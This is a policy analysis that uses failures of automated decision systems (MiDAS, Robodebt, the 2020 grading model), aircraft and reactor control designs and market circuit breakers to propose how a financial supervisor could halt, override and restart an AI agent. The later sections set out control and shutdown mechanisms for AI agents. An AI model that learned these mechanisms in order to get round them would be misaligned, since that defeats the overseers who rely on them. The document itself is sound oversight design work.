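Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money when it automated. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan (2024), and Michigan Public (2011) reported an audit's estimate that mistakes and fraud had cost the state $260 million. In October 2013 the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which decided who qualified for benefits and who had committed fraud. When a claimant's information conflicted with an employer's, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire and could treat a missing answer as fraud.

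Michigan's MiDAS system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of those were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was working through about 28,000 cases and had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The two shares differ too much for either to be a reliable error rate for the whole system.

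FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) suggests that journalists were reporting flaws in MiDAS from about spring 2015. That autumn the agency said employees would double-check the system's findings. This ended fully automatic accusations, but the agency kept the software, which was still in use in 2021, according to Bridge Michigan.

The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people it accused of fraud, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The agency could later cancel a fine of tens of thousands of dollars, but by then the state had considered the claimant a fraudster for months or years.

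### England's school grades in 2020

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers instead proposed a grade for each student and ranked the students within each grade, as the Office for Statistics Regulation (2020) explains. The education secretary told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of previous years as far as possible, according to the Economics Observatory.

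Ofqual's model relied heavily on each school's past results in a subject, and used the teachers' ranking of students to decide who got which grade. An excellent student at a school with weak past results could receive a lower grade than her teacher had proposed, and no examiner looked at her work. The model lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers had proposed for A-levels, the exams that decide most university places.

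Critics had questioned Ofqual's method for calculating grades before students received their results. Sherwood (2020) examined Ofqual's evidence on 26 July in *Ofqual’s Summer Symposium, Slide 12*. On 12 August, the day before the A-level results, Ofqual still called its approach the fairest available (*Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020*, 2020). Five days later, the government and Ofqual abandoned it because it had produced too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes, according to the UK government's *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*. Students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade (FE News, *Ofqual Guide to GCSE results 2020*, 2020).

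Ofqual could replace the grades quickly because it already had the teachers' grades on file, but the reversal caused new problems. Universities had begun to fill places based on the lower grades. Pearson withdrew the results for its vocational qualifications, called BTECs, the day before publication to bring them into line with the more generous school grades. Some subjects were marked more generously than others, and Ofqual concluded in *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) that it would have to even out these differences in 2021.

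### From the first warning to the stop

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | 2020 grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| First documented warning | Legal advice, November 2014 | Press reports, about spring 2015 | Published criticism, by 26 July 2020 |
| Stop | 19 November 2019 | Autumn 2015, when staff checks began | 17 August 2020 |
| Time from warning to stop | 5 years | About half a year | About 3 weeks |
| Likely cause of the stop | Solicitor-General's advice and court cases | Press criticism and a coming state audit | Public protest after the results |
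| Affected | About 433,000 people | 53,633 fraud cases, at least 20,000 people wrongly accused | A-level and GCSE students across England |
| Repair | Debts cancelled, about A$751 million to refund, two settlements | Fraud findings reviewed and many reversed | The higher of two grades |
| Not restored | Lives and health | Missed appeals, years under accusation | Some university places, comparable grades |

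The figure for Michigan makes the agency look faster than it was, because it is measured from press coverage. By then the agency had been using MiDAS to accuse people for about a year and a half, and many of them must have told the agency that the accusations were wrong.

Michigan could have used the results of appeals to decide when to stop its automated fraud findings. The state auditor found that only 8% of appeals upheld the finding of fraud. If each appeal had had a 92% chance of success from the start, independently of the others, a rule to stop once ten of the first twenty had succeeded would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of not being triggered. Wrongly accused people are more likely to appeal, so the 92% success rate is weak evidence about the findings that were not appealed, but it was reason enough to stop and check them. Michigan would also have needed to check a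 random sample of findings, because people who never received a proper notice did not appeal.

The agency had the authority to act, since it introduced the staff checks itself. It also had access to the appeal results but little financial reason to study them. A Guardian article in the AI Incident Database reports that the agency's contingent fund, made up mostly of fraud fines, grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million. This is only circumstantial evidence of a motive, but it supports giving the count of successful appeals to someone whose budget does not depend on the fines.

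For Robodebt, a legal trigger would have worked best, such as a rule that suspends a method as soon as a tribunal rejects it, unless the authority appeals within a month. This rule would have stopped Robodebt by mid-2017 at the latest, more than two years before it ended. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare departments finalise any draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not, and that they tell senior officials about significant tribunal decisions. These measures would inform officials but not force them to act.

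The officials who ran Robodebt had the authority to stop it, as the pause in January 2017 shows. It is harder to establish whether they knew it was unlawful. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that they did, and thought a massive blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of them new to the claimants' lawyers. After reading its report, Beach considered the case for deliberate or reckless misconduct even stronger for the period from 2017 onwards. The parties settled, so no court has decided the point, but officials within the departments seem mainly to have lacked the will to stop. The Cabinet committee and the Ombudsman, by contrast, lacked information because officials had withheld it. A tribunal should therefore report such rulings directly to an outside body.

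A limit on errors would not have helped with the school grades, because the model did roughly what the minister had asked for, and without exams there was no correct grade to compare its results with. Ofqual could have set a limit in advance on how many students might fall two or more grades below their teacher's proposal, and held back the results if the model exceeded it. It had the figures to check this before results day, but it had limited discretion because the minister wanted the usual distribution of grades. Once students protested, he and Ofqual reversed their position within four days.

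### More recent cases

Another Australian system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, penalises job seekers who miss appointments or refuse work. A 2022 change in the law required officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but nobody built this step into the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found that the resulting cancellations were unlawful. At least 964 had occurred by July 2024, and another 45 occurred after a pause had begun, according to the Brotherhood of St. Laurence's *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings* (2025).

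Officials could not easily have corrected the unlawful payment cancellations case by case, because the software also kept them from using their discretion, as iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had draft legal advice about the risk in March 2024. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* quotes the Ombudsman's finding that DEWR should have acted then, but left job seekers to bear the risk. The unlawful cancellations continued for about four more months.

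DEWR has since adopted something close to a written trigger. It says its secretary will stop decisions if he has reasonable concerns that the system is not operating lawfully. This threshold is usefully low because it doesn't require proof, but the secretary heads the department that runs the system and still decides whether the concerns are reasonable. DEWR has also restarted the framework in stages. Two parts resumed on 26 October 2026, while cancellations for refusing work stay paused until safeguards are in place (DEWR's *Payment suspension and cancellation decisions for work refusal failures*).

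Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a machine learning model to select people for fraud investigations. Journalists revealed in November 2024 that the model wrongly singled out certain groups. The data protection authority intervened from June 2025, and the agency suspended the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authorities suspend 'discriminatory' AI model*.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions kept a model that screens requests for advance benefit payments but stopped pausing people's claims during the fraud checks, according to the BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. A false alarm still takes up an official's time, but it no longer leaves a claimant without money.

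### What carries over to a financial supervisor

APRA, which supervises Australian banks and insurers, summarised the Robodebt royal commission's report in a two-page briefing, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The briefing lists more oversight of automated decisions among the key recommendations but does not discuss APRA's own systems.

The officials' behaviour is more relevant to financial supervision than the technology is. A supervisor that had promised savings from an AI agent, and cut staff to achieve them, would also find it hard to admit that the agent's method was unlawful. It could just as easily restart after fixing the problems people had complained about in its letters and leave the legal question open, as Human Services did in 2017.

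Finding the affected decisions could be harder with an AI agent. Income averaging was a single rule, so the Australian government could search for every debt that depended on it. An agent may treat two similar banks differently, and its mistakes may have no searchable feature in common.

Banks can also defend themselves better than welfare recipients. They have lawyers and would probably challenge a faulty method sooner. But a bank has to deal with the same supervisor for years, and may accept a doubtful decision to keep the relationship friendly. A candidate for a bank's board may withdraw rather than contest one.

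A financial supervisor would receive fewer warnings than Australia did. Australia's tribunal could reject income averaging 29 times because the scheme affected hundreds of thousands of people. The ECB takes far fewer decisions, and an agent might contribute to only a small share of them, so a pattern of lost cases may take years to appear. One successful challenge to an agent's method should therefore be enough to suspend the method until a lawyer from outside the department that runs the agent has examined it.

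## How reactors, aircraft and weapons divide control

Australian officials had years to stop Robodebt, but a pilot or reactor operator may have only seconds to act. Engineers therefore have to establish in advance who has control when a person and a machine disagree, how much time there is to act, what the safe state is, and who may restart the system. A financial supervisor has to answer the same questions for an AI agent, but usually has much more time to act.

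### Reactor protection

A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when measurements such as pressure or temperature cross fixed limits. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. The protection system cuts the current to the electromagnets, the rods fall into the core within a few seconds, and the chain reaction stops. A power failure also releases the rods.

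Many nuclear plants measure each quantity through four separate channels and shut down the reactor when any two of them cross the limit. Suppose, for illustration, that the channels fail independently and that each has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given period. If any one channel could shut down the reactor, false alarms would do so in 3.9% of periods. Requiring two channels reduces this to 0.06%, and the system would still miss only about four emergencies in a million.

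A failure at the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983 shows why that assumption matters. The plant's sensors detected a problem, but both circuit breakers that should have cut the current stuck. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds after the automatic signal, according to Generic Letter 83-28 (1983) from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The manual switch worked because it also acted on a second release device in each breaker, which the automatic signal did not use.

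The breakers had also failed three days earlier. That time an operator had pressed the switch at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, so staff did not notice the failure and restarted the plant. The Commission then told nuclear plant operators that, before restarting after any unplanned shutdown, they must establish its cause and how the safety equipment had responded.

The engineering standard IEEE 603, which US rules incorporate, requires a protective action to run to completion once it has begun. Only a deliberate act by an operator may then return the system to normal, even if the measurements have already recovered. Either the operator or the machine can shut the reactor down, and these requirements make it hard for either to stop a shutdown that the other has started.

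A reactor still produces about 6–7% of its full heat just after it shuts down, and needs cooling for a long time. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor shut down automatically and emergency pumps started, but the operators cut back the water because a misleading reading led them to think there was too much. The presidential commission on the accident (1979) concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if they had left the pumps running.

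### Überlingen and the rule to follow the machine

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system (TCAS) that exchanges signals with other aircraft nearby. If two aircraft come too close, their systems coordinate opposite manoeuvres and issue instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was working at two stations and noticed the conflict late. According to the 2004 report of Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, he told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on board both aircraft, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The controller could not see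 these instructions and repeated his own. The Russian crew followed the controller while the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

The BFU found that the crew had acted against the TCAS order, but it also criticised the rules on TCAS as incomplete and partly contradictory. The year before, two Japanese airliners had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of the system's.

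International rules now require pilots to follow an order from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even if a controller instructs them otherwise, unless the manoeuvre would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports that it is following such an order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path. When TCAS announces that the conflict is over, the crew returns to its earlier clearance and the controller takes charge again.

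This rule makes sense because TCAS has more current data than the controller and can coordinate the two aircraft. If each crew decided for itself whether to follow TCAS or the controller, both could make sensible choices and the aircraft could still collide.

### A system that waits for the pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they lose consciousness in a tight turn or concentrate too hard on a target. Since 2014, US F-16s have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that can take control. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency recovery and checks it against a digital map of the terrain. When almost no margin remains, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot.

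The system acts late because F-16 pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. If it stepped in ten seconds earlier, it would interrupt many safe manoeuvres, and pilots would want to switch it off. Pilots can also override it, which reduces safety only slightly because an unconscious pilot won't do so. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

Prompt Corrective Action, the US scheme for weak banks, also gives officials time to act before its strictest duty applies. But the late trigger works better in the aircraft, because height above the ground is a far more reliable measure than a failing bank's reported capital.

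### The cut-out on the Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could also overrule the machine, but two crews did not manage to do so in time. A function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. Two cockpit switches could disable it.

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. The captain used the switches and landed safely, but he did not fully record what had happened, according to the final report of Indonesia's accident investigators (2019). The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. They countered MCAS more than twenty times without using the switches, and then lost control. All 189 people on board died. The crew's manuals did not describe MCAS, and the faulty sensor had also set off other warnings that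 divided the pilots' attention.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to an unexpected MCAS movement, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The test conditions were therefore easier than those of a real failure.

After the first crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded crews how to use the switches. On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the crew used them little more than half a minute after MCAS first moved the nose down. But the switches that stopped MCAS also disabled the electric motor that the pilots needed to bring the nose back up. The aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel far enough. They seem to have switched the power back on to use the motor. MCAS then activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people. Ethiopian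 investigators blamed MCAS, while the US National Transportation Safety Board argued that their report did not adequately cover how the crew managed the aircraft's speed.

The FAA could have grounded the aircraft before the second crash. A US House committee (2020) revealed that in December 2018 the FAA had estimated that, without a repair, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, assuming 99 of 100 crews responded correctly. The FAA let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so, and lifted the ban 20 months later. The revised MCAS compares two sensors and pushes the nose down only once per event, by no more than the pilots can counter with the controls.

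### Human judgement in US weapons policy

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon, and US policy does not require a person to approve each use of force.

A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects targets itself, but the operator can end the engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. The directive also allows autonomous weapons without this supervision, though operators of any such weapon must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.

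The commander's judgement may therefore lie mostly in deciding where and for how long to use the weapon. The directive requires testing to show that a weapon can complete its engagements within the intended time and area. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing, even if nobody has noticed the problem. A supervisor could set the same limit in an agent's mandate by giving each batch of letters a closing time, after which the agent must ask before sending the rest.

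Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before the military uses it. A substantial change in the algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review. The directive exempts from senior review some systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against very fast or massed attacks. An operator must supervise these systems and be able to intervene, and the systems may select only objects such as incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

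Ceasing fire is not always safe, because it may leave a ship undefended. So the directive calls for the risk of unintended engagements to be acceptable, and states that this does not mean never engaging.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to give information about specific weapons under review. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision clarified the process without imposing major new limits.

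### The directive in 2026

The 2023 text was still the latest version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In May, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, told senators that the policy "absolutely needs updating", as Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) reports. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered a revision within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 requirements are the best available guide but may no longer be current.

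The revision will have to deal with software that helps to choose targets but is not itself a weapon. The 2023 directive covers only weapon systems, yet a commander who accepts a list of targets from such software may decide very little. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* prefers tighter definitions within the existing directive. Germany's section 35a similarly leaves out software that recommends decisions.

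Military planning is moving towards more autonomy. A targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. In NDTV's version of the report, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible if the official meant current systems. The Pentagon is also setting up a command for autonomous warfare, which should reach initial operations by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

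People can intervene only if somebody monitors the system after it enters service. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey covered ten of more than 300, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

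NSPM-11 also requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A financial supervisor that rents a model has a similar problem, because it cannot claim sovereign override if the vendor can replace the model overnight. But the supervisor should not copy the rule in full, because a vendor may be the first to discover a dangerous fault. A contract could let the vendor halt the model at once if it alerts the supervisor, but require the supervisor's consent for any replacement.

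### Who should prevail

| Design | Who prevails | Time to act | Safe state | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection | Whoever orders the shutdown | Seconds | Rods in and cooling on | Operators, after a review of the cause |
| TCAS | The system over the controller; the pilot if the manoeuvre is dangerous | 15–35 seconds | Aircraft at different heights | Crew and controller, once the conflict is over |
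| Ground-collision avoidance | The pilot | A second or two | Wings level, climbing | The system returns control itself |
| 737 MAX before the repair | The pilots, if they found the switches in time | Seconds to minutes | MCAS off and the nose under control | The crew in flight, regulators after the grounding |
| Weapons under the 2023 directive | The operator, where the weapon is supervised | Seconds to hours | Depends on the threat | Operators; senior officials after a major change |

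When human and machine instructions conflict, priority should go to whichever source normally has the better information about that kind of situation, because nobody can establish in the moment which is right. The Russian crew at Überlingen was wrong to follow the controller over TCAS, which had data from both aircraft, including some the controller lacked. The Lion Air captain was right to switch off MCAS, which relied on one broken sensor, while the pilots could see that the nose was not too high. Both crews had little time, so time alone cannot explain why machine priority was better in one case and human priority in the other.

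Time matters because people need it to turn information into action. With ten minutes, a pilot could have worked out what MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, was doing. A known safe state matters because a machine can move to it without diagnosing the problem. For example, a reactor's protection system can drop the control rods when pressure rises, whatever the cause.

Accident cases are a biased sample because investigators write long reports about collisions but few about the many conflicts that crews resolve correctly. These cases show how a division of control can fail, but not how often.

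### Applying the four questions to a supervisor

An official reviewing a letter to a bank can take an hour, phone the bank or wait until the next day, and can obtain information that the agent lacks. Experiments show that such reviewers still miss errors, but the supervisor can give them more time, which an aircraft designer cannot do for pilots. There is therefore little reason to let an agent overrule an official who wants to stop it or change its proposal.

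Bank runs are the main exception to this slow pace. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Even this run left hours for the decisive acts, such as lending the bank money or closing it. Someone could cite the speed of the run as a reason to give agents more power, just as the speed of future warfare is used in the targeting doctrine, but an agent can save time by collecting the bank's cash figures every few minutes without having any power to act on them.

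The safe state is harder to define for supervisory AI than for a reactor. An agent that sends letters can usually stop safely, but stopping a tool that monitors deposits could leave a failing bank unwatched on the day it runs out of cash. Legal deadlines also keep running while a tool that sorts notifications is off. The supervisor should therefore define the safe state separately for each function before the system starts operating.

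Where it is safe to send no letters, the supervisor could copy the reactor design in which control rods fall into the core when power is lost. The agent's permission to send letters would expire every hour unless the logging service and the official on duty both renewed it. If the network failed or the official went home, the letters would stop without an order. This would occasionally stop letters needlessly, which matters little for routine requests.

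Voting among channels could help with weak signals. A few complaints from banks, a small rise in sampled errors, a changed answer in the weekly test or a successful appeal might not justify suspending an agent on its own. The supervisor could suspend the agent when any two occur in the same week. The signals are not fully independent, since one bad template could cause both complaints and sampled errors, but the agent would then have a real fault. A clear breach of the mandate should still be enough by itself to stop the agent.

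Salem's second release device suggests giving the manual stop a separate route. If the automatic trigger and the official's stop button both work through the mail gateway, a fault in the gateway disables both. The official should also be able to cancel the agent's login through a different system.

The 737 MAX's switches removed a tool the crew needed to correct the problem. A supervisor could make the same mistake if suspending the agent also locked officials out of its log, its list of sent letters or the function for withdrawing them. The monthly test should therefore include recalling a letter after stopping the agent. The official who stops an agent also has to record what she saw and did, or a colleague on the next shift may restart it before the fault is fixed.

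The supervisor also needs a rule for conflicting instructions. Suppose an agent asks a bank for its loan data by Friday, and an official who doesn't know about the request phones the bank and tells it to send nothing until an inspection next month. At Überlingen, the Russian crew had seconds to choose between conflicting orders from an automated system and a controller. The bank has time to ask which instruction to follow, but it may hesitate to question its supervisor. Every automated letter should state that an official's instruction takes precedence, and the official's screen should show what the agent has already requested.

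A machine may still overrule an official, but only to hold an action back. If she is about to send a bank's cash figures to an unknown address, the gateway can hold the message until a second official confirms it. The delay is short, and the check may catch a wrong letter in the address that she overlooked. During a bank run, when a delay could do serious harm, a duty officer has to be available to release the message within minutes.

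## How securities markets halt trading and cancel trades

Securities markets already let software hold back people's orders, under limits that traders mostly know in advance. Exchanges have also cancelled trades in bulk, so they are the closest model for an authority that must stop an AI agent and undo its actions.

### From a single order to the whole market

Brokers make the first check, before an order reaches an exchange. Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct market access to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. A broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year, as the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains.

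The EU's technical standard for firms that trade by algorithm requires a kill switch that lets a firm immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. It also limits how many times a trading strategy may repeat automatically, after which the system shuts down until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A parallel standard, quoted in the High Court's *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (2023), requires exchanges to have a kill switch too, and to be able to use it when, for example, a member's orders are erroneous duplicates. A kill switch cancels only unexecuted orders, so completed trades stand unless the exchange cancels them separately.

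US exchanges add limits on the price of each share and on the fall of the whole market:

| Layer | Limit | Effect | Return to trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | The broker's own limits on price, size and capital | Software rejects the order | The broker corrects the order |
| One share | For most large companies, 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price is stuck at the limit for 15 seconds | An auction |
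| Whole market | The S&P 500 share index falls 7%, then 13%, below the previous day's close | All shares stop trading for 15 minutes each time | Auctions |
| Whole market | The index falls 20% | Trading ends for the day | The next trading day |

Suppose bad news arrives overnight. At 10:00 a clerk tries to sell 4 million shares instead of 40,000, and the broker's software rejects the order. At 10:20 sellers push a large bank's share from $100 to $95, the bottom of its permitted price band. Nobody buys at that price for 15 seconds, so trading in the share stops for five minutes. The exchange then collects orders and reopens trading at the single price that matches the most of them.

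At 11:10 the index reaches 4,650, down 7%, and all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. At 13:40 it reaches 4,350, down 13%, and trading stops again. If it had first reached 4,350 at 15:30, trading would have continued, because the 7% and 13% halts do not apply after 15:25. A fall to 4,000 at any time would close the market.

The price bands respond to how fast a share's price moves, while the market-wide halts depend on how far the market has fallen. A share that loses 1% every ten minutes falls 19% in three and a half hours without a pause, because its band moves down with it.

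### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

Knight had installed new code on its order router, a program that splits customers' large orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The code reused a flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 it moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

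When the market opened, the eighth server read the flag the old way. It no longer received the count of shares already traded, so it kept sending orders. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

Knight had several chances to stop this. From about 8:01, an hour and a half before trading began, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff did not act on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed that limit within the first second. But the monitoring tool did not display the limit, raised no automatic alarm and could not block orders.

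Staff then looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse by activating Power Peg there too. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A rollback normally includes reinstalling an earlier version, but Knight's earlier version contained the fault. Knight should have disconnected the router before trying to repair it.

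Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC (2013) brought under Rule 15c3-5. The rule had applied for about a year when Knight's router failed, and the firm's compliance staff had concluded that Knight met it. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. Ten months before the failure, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake, and it had fixed only that problem.

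The market-wide halts could not have helped Knight, because the index barely moved that day. Knight also could not have all its trades cancelled. After a sudden crash in May 2010, US exchanges had cancelled trades made more than 60% away from earlier prices, a threshold they chose only after the event. They then adopted fixed criteria, under which the New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved by at least 30%. Knight bore the remaining losses, but other traders could rely on a rule set before the mistake.

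### China's four-day breaker

China introduced a market-wide halt, or circuit breaker, at the start of 2016. If the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved 7%, the market closed for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% in the early afternoon. Trading resumed after the pause, and within about six minutes the fall reached 7%. On 7 January the market closed before 10:00, after about 15 minutes of trading. The securities regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

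A likely explanation is that investors sold faster because they feared being unable to sell later. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 theoretical paper that traders may sell earlier when a halt is near, which makes the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, reaches a similar result with a more detailed model, in which prices also become more volatile as the market approaches the threshold.

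The evidence from actual markets is mixed. The US market reached its 7% threshold on four days in March 2020 but never reached the 13% threshold. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and calmed trading, though its members had helped to design and run the system. In China, other causes also contributed to the falls, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large investors. The Shanghai market fell more than 5% again on 11 January, when no breaker was in force.

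China's two thresholds for halting trading were only two percentage points apart, in a market that had moved more than 5% on several days in 2015. Once trading resumed after the first halt, an investor had good reason to expect the second within minutes. In the United States, the market must fall another six points after the first pause to trigger the second, and another seven after that before it closes.

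### Nickel, March 2022

In early March 2022 several companies had large short positions in nickel, which would lose money if the price rose. The price rose after Russia invaded Ukraine. Traders with short positions had to deposit more cash as security, known as margin, or buy nickel contracts to limit their losses, and their buying pushed the price up further. Much of this trading took place on the London Metal Exchange (LME), the world's main market for industrial metals.

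| London time | Price per tonne | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March, 1:00 | Just under $30,000 | Trading opens, and the price soon reaches the exchange's price band |
| 7 March, close | $48,078 | Record demands for margin during the day |
| 8 March, 4:49 | About $60,000 | Staff in Hong Kong switch off the price bands |
| 8 March, 6:08 | $101,365 | Peak |
| 8 March, 8:15 | Above $80,000 | The LME suspends nickel trading |
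| 8 March, 12:05 | – | The LME cancels all nickel trades made since midnight |

The cancelled trades were worth about $12 billion. Matthew Chamberlain, the LME's chief executive, decided to cancel them after a 52-minute remote meeting with at least 24 other executives. According to the Court of Appeal's *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (2024), they considered letting the trades stand, adjusting the prices, or cancelling. If the trades stood at their agreed prices, traders would owe another $19.75 billion in margin, and the LME expected at least five members to default. Adjusting the prices would have bound traders to prices they had not agreed to.

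The executives also considered keeping the trades but calculating margin from the previous day's price. This would have reduced the additional margin to $750 million according to the High Court, or $570 million according to the Court of Appeal. The head of the LME's clearing house, which guarantees the trades, rejected the idea because it would have left the clearing house with too little security, and he thought some members might still default.

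Nobody at the meeting could say when the market had become disorderly, so Chamberlain went back to the "last known good state", the previous evening's close. Like restoring a checkpoint, this had the drawback of also removing early trades that may have been sound.

The exchange could have suspended trading earlier and had fewer trades to cancel. Chamberlain concluded by about 5:50 that the market was disorderly, but trading continued for almost another two and a half hours. Jane Street, one of the trading firms that later sued, made its last trade one minute before the suspension.

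### What the courts and the regulator found

The LME is a commercial company, but the law treats it as a public authority when it regulates its market, so traders could ask the courts to review the cancellation. Elliott, a group of investment funds, claimed to have lost $456 million in profits, and Jane Street about $15 million. They argued that the LME had heard from members who feared default but not from those who would lose from the cancellation. Jane Street also said that traders should be able to rely on trades made in good faith (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*).

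The LME won in both courts, and the Supreme Court refused Elliott permission to appeal in January 2025, according to the LME's *Judicial review* page. The Court of Appeal did correct the High Court on two points. It held that judges can decide for themselves what fairness requires, instead of leaving the exchange wide discretion over whom to consult, and that Elliott's trades were property even though they had not been cleared. But the situation was too urgent for more consultation than the suspension notice had offered, as the law firm Freshfields explains. In that notice, the exchange announced that it might reverse or adjust earlier trades, and Elliott learned of it within minutes. The property right did not help Elliott either, because its trades had been subject to cancellation from the start, according to Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*.

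Stephenson Harwood's *Court of Appeal finds for London Metal Exchange* notes that the cancellation was lawful even though the LME had no cancellation policy. Traders therefore knew that the exchange could cancel trades in exceptional cases, but they had no criteria for predicting when it would.

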